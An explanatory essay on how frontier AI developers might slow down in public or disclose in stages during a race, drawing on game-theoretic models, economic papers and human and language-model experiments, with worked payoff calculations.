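# Cautious Public Entry and Staged Disclosure in AI Development Races

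## What cautious entry and staged disclosure mean in a race

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Being ahead brings customers and investment, and some governments think it will also bring military power. But the faster a company moves, the less time it has to find out whether its systems are dangerous. A race is a competition in which being ahead is rewarded and risk grows with speed. A developer is a company or state project that builds frontier systems.

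A single developer can try cautious entry and staged disclosure without waiting for a treaty. It can join the race late or slowly, where its rivals can watch, and reveal what it has built in stages, in the hope that they will then race less. The worry is that they will overtake it instead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement calls for the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

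### The terms

- **Cautious entry** is joining a race later, smaller or slower than one could. Example: a company that has the chips to train a frontier model but spends its first two years on small ones.
- **Public entry** is joining in a way that rivals can observe, and stating one's aims and progress. Example: Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field) with over $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, recount.
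- **Staged disclosure** is revealing a system's existence, capabilities, methods or risks in steps instead of all at once. Example: OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, smallest first.
- **Restricted release** is announcing a model while giving access only to selected users. Example: OpenAI at first offered GPT-3, in 2020, only to people whom it picked from a waiting list.
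- **Quiet delay** is holding a finished model back without announcing it. Example: Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the safety properties, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Council on Foreign Relations.

Caution and publicity are separate choices, and rivals can respond to a developer's caution only if they can see it. Anthropic delayed the first Claude in secret. The delay may have made the product safer, but it could hardly have reassured a rival who did not know the model existed. Alibaba's announcement was public and, if anything, fast. A state could also race in a secret facility, which many people fear.

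Developers also choose what to reveal. They can reveal that a project exists, as Alibaba mostly did with its roadmap. They can show what a system can do while withholding the method, as OpenAI did in September 2024 with o1, its first "reasoning" model. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the release still revealed a lot by showing that the approach could scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Developers can also publish the method itself, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. They can report risks found by their testers, as many do in the "system cards" that accompany new models. They can also announce that they have stopped work.

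Anthropic provides a recent case of this last kind. In an essay dated 30 November 2026, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the pretraining (the long first phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported this as a revelation, but investors could have read a version of it a month earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, already listed a delay of "more than a month" among its risk factors. The news of the pause therefore came out in stages, to different audiences.

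### Four premises

The case for holding back in public is an argument with four premises:

1. Rivals see the restraint.
2. They believe it.
3. It changes their best reply, meaning the action that serves a rival best given what the other side does.
4. The restrained developer stays important enough to matter.

If all four hold, rivals race less. If any one fails, the developer has slowed down without getting its rivals to do the same, although it may still have made its own product safer.

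Anthropic's six weeks are a useful trial. Rivals certainly heard about them. Belief is harder: as Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day on which training starts. The blogger nonetheless accepts that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. (A penalty for lying is one source of a costly signal, an action that a sincere sender can afford and an insincere one would not find worth its cost.)

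There has been a good deal of agreeable talk about the third premise so far. When Amodei first called for a slower pace, in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But an endorsement is easy to give, and it does not show that anyone's best reply has changed.

People disagree most about the facts behind premise four. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay is a real sacrifice, but a few more could use up a lead entirely. Fudan University relays the argument that a single laboratory that pauses will fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims, so a pause should be collective and conditional. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more favorable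 picture of the American lead as a whole. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. On these figures, American developers who held models back would slow their followers by leaving them less to copy. This mechanism differs from premise three because it works whether or not the followers want to be careful.

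### Three small games

Game theory can isolate the third premise. Suppose two developers each choose either caution or racing, and one moves first, publicly and irrevocably. The rival sees the move and cannot doubt it, and its payoff depends on that move. The other three premises therefore hold by assumption. The table gives a player's payoff in each outcome; higher is better.

| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
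|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| It is cautious alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the first mover is cautious, its rival gets 3 for caution and 4 for racing. The rival therefore races, even though it has seen the caution and believes it, and the first mover gets 0. If the first mover races, the rival gets 0 for caution and 1 for racing, so it also races. Foreseeing this, the first mover races, and each side gets 1 when both could have had 3.

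In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, if the first mover is cautious, the rival gets 3 for joining in and 2 for racing alone, so it joins in and both get 3. If the first mover races, the rival races too, and each gets 1. The first mover therefore prefers caution on purely selfish grounds. Moving first in public matters because, if both sides had to choose at the same moment, each might race merely from fear that the other would. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) therefore treats mutual confidence as the main difficulty in a game of this type.

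Chicken takes its name from two drivers who steer at each other to see who swerves. If the first mover is cautious, the rival races because it gets 4 instead of 3, and the first mover gets 1. If the first mover races, the rival gives way because it gets 1 instead of the 0 from a collision, and the first mover gets 4. Public commitment is valuable in this game too, but to the developer that races. A developer that mistakes chicken for an assurance game will announce its caution, and its rival will race and get 4.

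The first two columns of the table differ only in the payoff to racing alone. Developers have the same fear of a rival who races in both columns, but the payoff to racing alone determines whether a developer would still prefer to race after its rival has stopped.

### What decides which game it is

What cautious entry and staged disclosure mean in a race depends largely on the shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, works through toy examples in which two players decide whether to build a weapon. In the first, a builder loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building whatever the rival does. In the second, any building destroys everything, and each player loses 10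 as a result. Neither player then wants to build, even if the rival does. In the third, any building brings a 50% chance of destruction. If only one player builds, the builder expects to lose 1 and the other player 10. If both build, each expects to lose 6, and if neither builds, they lose nothing. Each player's best choice is to copy the rival, which makes this an assurance game.

With the same payoffs, the race is an assurance game when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%, so a developer would have to be very pessimistic to face one. But the 45% threshold depends on treating extinction as no worse than defeat (10 units either way), and Grace says she made the numbers up.

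The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a more general rule. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss in a disaster, and p the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A lone builder expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is better than 0 only if p is below W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how much a developer would hate to lose the race.

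One commenter objected that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, since the winner's values would shape the whole future, and added that a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing has a personal reason to hurry. Either point raises the threshold. Each developer also applies its own estimate of p. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer who puts the risk at 20% faces an assurance game, while a rival who puts it at 2% faces a prisoner's dilemma. The rival will race however cautious the first developer appears.

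In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each, so trusting each other to play safe would not make them better off. Game theorists call this deadlock. The danger appears only over the whole race, where a pair that always plays safe expects 59 each and a pair that never does expects 68 each multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair does worse once the accumulated risk passes about 13%.

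### Whether AI development is a race at all

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against a view that has influential supporters. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. The US government's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The serious argument behind the slogan is that a small lead could become permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that a side only months behind might never catch up, which would make any arms control unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas making a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A side that abstained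 from building one would have nothing to retaliate with.

In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz splits the case for racing into four claims: that an AI able to give one superpower decisive dominance is possible; that it would be good for the United States to build it first; that the United States can do so soon enough to justify the investment; and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. Advocates of racing mostly argue for the last claim and assume the rest. But the last claim depends on how rivals respond, so showing how much the winner would gain cannot settle it.

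Some critics of the race metaphor object that AI development has no clear finish line. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes a contest with no clear prize or end, and the Lowy Institute has published a similar criticism. Arbel and Tokson develop the criticism furthest, arguing that AI knowledge leaks through papers, poached staff and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. On distillation, Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that Chinese developers ran through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted decades, but those leads depend on factories and tacit skill. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might make a lead compound, though they doubt the returns would be steep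 enough.

This objection is right about the metaphor, but it does less to undermine the argument about incentives. A competition can reward speed indefinitely without having a finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models one in which a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and racing can still be an equilibrium. The leakiness of knowledge does affect the size of the prize. If a lead lasts only months, W is small, the threshold W/(W + D) falls, and an assurance game becomes more likely at any given level of risk.

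Grace objects that the incentives may not favor racing. Writing in Time in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. All of them could get across by stepping carefully. One of them reasons that a sprint might break the ice under everybody, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go for it. Even then, the best selfish move may be to walk. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that the sight of developers racing doesn't show whether racing is in their interest, since cities can compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

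Grace has also built a model that shows a different way for a restrained developer to stay important. In it, a player should put everything into safety even though its opponent is racing and will certainly win, because half of the player's safety work carries over to the opponent.

The weakness of the thin-ice analogy is that it requires the crowd to agree that the ice is thin. Grace acknowledges that researchers and investors who chase fame and fortune may care a great deal about who arrives first, even where the public does not, so for them it may really be a race.

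Talk of a race can also produce one, Arbel and Tokson warn, because each country's acceleration looks like aggression to the other. This matters less in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway, than in an assurance game, where believing that a rival will race is enough to make racing the best reply. A government that keeps announcing its determination to win encourages that belief. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mateusz similarly reads the evidence as showing more interest in particular applications of AI than in world domination, but notes that the Chinese Communist Party has not stated a clear view. Alibaba's roadmap points the other way, though it is one company's plan and not the state's.

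## When one developer's slowing makes rivals slow

In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, each developer chooses once. Real developers can slow down, watch what their rivals do, and speed up again if they don't like what they see. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a race with this feature and ask when two developers that care only about profit will slow down without a government forcing them to.

### Racing and pacing

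In the game, each developer chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so pausing does not reduce it. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate g, below full speed. While the leading developer is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the leader passes it, both developers face a shared hazard of disaster, which can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

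Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety allows, which here means moving along the threshold at speed g. A developer that has already overshot the threshold can't make itself safe just by stopping, because its existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Each developer's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Suppose the two are level and exactly on the threshold. If one slows from full speed to g, it loses α(1 − g) in profit growth. If its rival slows to g too, it regains β(1 − g) because the rival takes less of its business, so its net loss falls to (1 − g)(α − β).

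In return, the developer gets a lower risk of disaster. That risk climbs as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh boil it down to one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as the real race, with its climbing risk. Comparing the effective hazard with the two prices gives three regions. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither developer gains by departing alone.)

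- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing from a level start is not. Either developer can secure at least the payoff of a joint race by racing, since its rival can't go faster than full speed. That payoff beats pacing, so each of them takes it.
- If the effective hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both developers would be better off pacing, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races.
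- If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. A leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never lets up, because the safety is worth more to it than the lost ground.

A public slowdown can influence a rival most in the middle region, where the same technology and the same danger can lead developers either to race or to hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Below that region, the rival will race however sincere the slowdown is. Above it, each developer has its own reasons to hold back.

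### The same slowdown with two endings

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate r of 3. They choose the risk so that the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle region between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. When the developers start level on the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400 per unit of initial profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345. Each developer would gain about 16% if both paced instead of racing.

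Now suppose one developer is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader slows to half speed, but the follower does not slow until it has caught up, which takes 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader's profits stay constant, because its own progress adds exactly as much as the follower's progress takes away.

Whether the leader benefits from slowing down depends on what the follower does next. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again too, having given up its lead for a short safe interval. Fudenberg and Koh put the value of this at 0.3396, against 0.3448 from racing at once, so a leader that expects the follower to keep racing will not slow down. If the follower instead paces once it catches up, the two stay on the threshold for good, and by the same formulas the slowdown is worth about 0.370.

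The leader therefore risks losing 1.5% to gain 7%. The paper does not calculate a threshold, but its numbers imply that slowing is better than racing if the leader thinks there is only a little more than about a 17% chance that the follower will pace after catching up. But the potential loss from slowing rises quickly with the size of the lead. If the follower were 0.3 behind instead of 0.1, slowing at once would be worth 0.3444 to the leader even if the follower were certain to pace afterwards, slightly less than racing.

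In the pacing equilibrium, a leader cannot slow its rival and stay ahead, because the rival slows only after the leader has let it catch up. The follower also has a strategic reason to hurry, since the leader might not wait if catching up took too long. A developer that slows down in this model remains important but has to accept being its rival's equal.

The leader also has to slow down early. If it is only slightly past the threshold, it will pause and let safety and its rival catch up. If safety is far behind, the leader will race forever, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to disaster for too long.

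Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favor pacing, but none of them guarantees it in the middle region. When risk rises linearly with distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed, so developers who expect each other to race may keep racing.

Developers could also back up their pacing with a threat that if either ever stops pacing, both will race forever. The threat is credible if the hazard has a ceiling no higher than (1 − g)α, and it then sustains pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. So the threat does not let developers pace at any lower level of danger than before. It also requires developers to notice when one of them stops pacing, and in the basic version of the model they see each other's capabilities instantly.

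It is harder to accept the assumption that both developers know where the threshold is and agree on how dangerous it is to cross. Real developers disagree about both, and, as in the simpler games, one that sees little danger has no reason to follow one that sees a lot. The model also assumes that developers lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if developers also cared about the harm to everyone else.

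### What one developer's restraint buys

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model with three developers to estimate how much rivals would slow if one developer simply held back throughout the race. The race runs from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A larger share gets it to the end sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. But safety knowledge builds up with time, so a faster developer reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control its models. All three share the hazard of a catastrophe.

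When all three developers race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, extend the time to finish to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

The gap is so wide because a racing developer will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas under a common rule 0.25 points would be enough. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the fact that each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

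Gan then fixes one developer at a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best replies.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one developer nearly gives up capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. Their progress slows by less than that cut suggests, because computing power keeps growing and extra research has diminishing returns. Under the model's formula for arrival dates, the rivals finish in about 20 months instead of 18.

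Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained developer, not its rivals. Each developer in the model accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, and the restrained one removes nearly all of its own third. That alone would lower the risk from 75% to about 61% if the rivals carried on as before. Their slowing lowers it by only about four more points. The restrained developer also arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred, so it is very unlikely to stay important enough to matter. (These figures follow from the model's formulas; the paper does not report them.)

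When one developer slows, its two rivals can slow too because each expects a larger share of the prize. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe and relatively less to gain by arriving another month earlier. With three developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one developer.

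Even a modest common rule lowers the risk more than drastic restraint by one developer. If all three accept a delay of no more than 12 months, the risk falls to 47%, compared with 57% when one of them nearly stops.

Gan stresses that the 18 months and the 75% are illustrative. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, and chooses the strength of the contest to reproduce that share. In the resulting contest, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan further assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value.

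The model calculates the 69 months, but the result depends on those inputs. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, no level of competition makes developers choose the assumed amount of research, and the calculation no longer works. Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers that report median risks of 5% to 10%. Those estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The direction of the result on restraint by a single developer seems more trustworthy than its size.

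The two models seem to disagree about whether slowing is contagious because they give rivals different choices. Gan's developers each pick one research share and keep it for the whole period, so none can slow down for a few months and then speed up again if the others don't slow too. The rivals of a restrained developer know that it will stay restrained whatever they do, so they lose nothing by racing past it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a follower that races after catching up loses the leader's restraint, so pacing is its best reply. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down should therefore keep the ability to speed up again and let them know it, because its caution gives them much less incentive to slow if they can't lose it by racing.

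### Whether more danger means more restraint

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026, first released December 2025) argues that greater danger need not slow a race at all, whereas for Fudenberg and Koh it favors pacing. Tan considers the last moment of the race, when two players must decide whether to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do all human cognitive work).

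To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose deploying costs 10 and the system has an even chance of being safe. A safe system is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other player. If the system is unsafe, deploying it makes both players lose 100. The expected payoff from deploying first is therefore ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 − 10 = −10. Waiting while the rival deploys has an expected payoff of −50, so a player that expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying first.

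If the cost of disaster doubles to 200, the payoffs become −60 for deploying and −100 for waiting. Deploying is still better by 40 because the disaster hits both players equally and cancels out. With these numbers, a player will deploy to forestall its rival if a safe system is worth more than 20. It expects a positive return only if the system is worth more than 120, or 220 after the doubling. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows with the danger because only the upper threshold rises.

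The algebra is right but depends on the rival deploying if the player does not, as Tan acknowledges. Tan contrasts the result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, who find that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas the paper describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given.

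Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much depends on whether the other side will also hold off. In a nuclear standoff it will, so a side that waits survives, and waiting is worth roughly 0 instead of −50. A player in the example would then deploy only above 120, and the worse the disaster, the longer it would hold off. A public slowdown, if rivals believe it, changes whether they hold off, which Tan treats as fixed. The model is therefore a good account of what happens when nobody can make a slowdown believable, but it is weak evidence that believable slowdowns are impossible.

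Tan's second result is more troubling for cautious developers. A player that thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40% has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which is the difference in safety multiplied by the cost of disaster, or 0.1 × 100 = 10. In this example, the premium covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy a system of almost no commercial value just to keep its rival from deploying first. The premium rises with the cost of disaster, so the players who worry most about catastrophe and think least of their rivals' safety work have the strongest motive to hurry. A developer that convinces its rivals that its systems are safe gives them less reason to deploy first.

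Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about states. In their model, two states each choose either to race toward superintelligence, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control, or to pause. A state that pauses is safe if it wins but is more likely to lose. They measure the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Above one threshold of harm, a state will pause if its rival pauses, and above a higher threshold, it will pause even if its rival races.

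Their formulas give concrete values for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, when both are fairly sure what superintelligence requires. (The model's uncertainty parameter is then 0.1, and the chance of losing between two evenly matched states is ½.)

- A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if the cost is above (1/0.15) × (1 − e^−1.5) × ½ − 1, or about 1.6.
- It pauses even against a racing rival if the cost is above (0.85/0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × ½ − 1, or about 8.9.

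Both states race when losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, a region the paper calls Preemption. Both pause when the ratio is above 8.9, which it calls Safe Harmony. The region between, Trust, is an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the same three regions, though the two models share little beyond the hazard. If losing control would be three times as bad as winning is good, a moratorium is in both states' interest, but if either expects the other to break it, racing is in both states' interest instead.

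Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers both thresholds (to about 0.8 and 2.2 when the model's measure of it doubles), because a sprint is then less certain to win. A smaller prize also lowers both. These findings are encouraging for advocates of a pause, since governments argue about the size of the prize and the certainty of winning it, and could be persuaded to lower their estimates of both.

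The fourth world, Subversion, matters more to a developer or state that is ahead. Suppose that the frontrunner would win nine times in ten if both sides made the same choice, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races even though the frontrunner has paused, because doing so lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 90% to about 67%. The frontrunner's caution is sincere and visible, but it makes racing more attractive to the laggard.

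The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of researchers. The game has two players who choose once, and it ends when somebody builds a superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that either government now puts the cost above the threshold. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The algebra holds up regardless, but both points are reasons for some caution about the claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely.

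### What players do in experimental races

All of these models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment on how real people behave. Participants were paired online, and each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could then lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

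The experimenters had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose safety significantly more often than players facing 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent made one. In a logistic regression, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 83% (coefficient 0.607) for a player who was level and had just played safe. Each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296), and each step behind raised them.

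The evidence for the second pattern is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. It also applies only when both players have just played safe. When a player has just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimated chance of another unsafe move rises with that player's lead instead of falling. Players in this game can get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than their opponents, so the experiment gives a cautious developer little reason to hope that a rival will feel secure and relax straight after pulling ahead.

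The finding about the opponent's last move is stronger and fits the theory of assurance games. But the experimenters did not control anyone's moves, so both players may have been reacting to the earlier history of their race, and the paper warns against reading the associations as causes. The game also lacked a shared hazard, since an unsafe player endangered only itself, and only if it won or tied. A player who was certain to lose could play unsafely without risk, which would be enough to explain some desperate play by those who were behind. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether people match a rival's recklessness, but little about whether they would join in a rival's caution to avert a common disaster.

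The two experimenters were also on the team that repeated the race with language models as the players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the two-player game and compared their first five rounds with the human participants'. The people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

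The models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move. The opponent's last move carried about half of the predictive weight for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no single factor strongly influenced its choices. A cautious move that would slow one of these players might therefore have no effect on another, even if both race equally hard on average.

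The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for one small model outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. In a separate test, giving it the correct arithmetic for each move raised its rate of unsafe play from 52% to 61%. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they used. Instructions could also change how a model responded to its position. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played more unsafely when it was behind, much as people seemed to, but after prompts to favor risk it did so when it was ahead.

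## What disclosure tells rivals and how it changes the race

When a developer publishes a benchmark score, its rivals learn how far ahead it is. If it also publishes the training method, they can catch up. If it announces that it has stopped training, they learn that they could overtake it, or that they could stop too without falling behind. One announcement can disclose capability, method and a decision to slow, but each affects the race through a different mechanism, and disclosing one can undo the good done by disclosing another.

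### Revealing capability

Rivals may take more risks when they know their position in the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a simple model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions. This is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it down. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.25, the probability of disaster is 0.75.

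Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, the case of full information takes one line of algebra. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way pays s − Δ, and losing pays (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays behind only if

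s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing, which is Δ/e, or 1 if its advantage Δ is greater than e.

Suppose the advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The leader would like to choose a safety level of 0.5, but the laggard could then win with a level just under 0.3, which would give it far more than the 0.1 it would get by losing. If the leader chooses 0.25 instead, the laggard gets 0.05 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.25 and wins, with a 75% chance of disaster.

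Now suppose that neither team knows any capabilities. If both choose safety s, each wins half the time. A team that adds a small amount of safety, x, gains x/2 in expected payoff, but its chance of winning falls by x/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e). With full information, the average gap between the teams is μ/3, so average safety is only μ/(3e). (Both formulas hold if μ is below e.)

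In this case, revealing both capabilities makes the race safer only if the gap is more than half of μ, which happens one time in four. The rest of the time, the teams learn they are close, and the leader has to drop precautions it would have kept if neither had known.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 0.6) | Skill matters a lot (μ = 3) |
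|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 63% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 12% |
| Everyone's capability | 75% | 24% |

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the formula behind the last row. The other rows follow from the same payoffs. (A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.)

Risk is lowest in both columns when developers don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, which supports the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that information adds to the danger. But real developers know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison for them. Revealing everyone's position lowers the risk slightly if skill matters little, but doubles it if skill matters a lot.

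More teams also make the race more dangerous. With full information, the leader's safety depends on its advantage over the second-best team, and the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). With five teams instead of two, the risk in the last row rises from 75% to 88% in the first column and from 24% to 47% in the second. A newcomer that enters cautiously and in public could therefore increase the danger just by being close to the leader.

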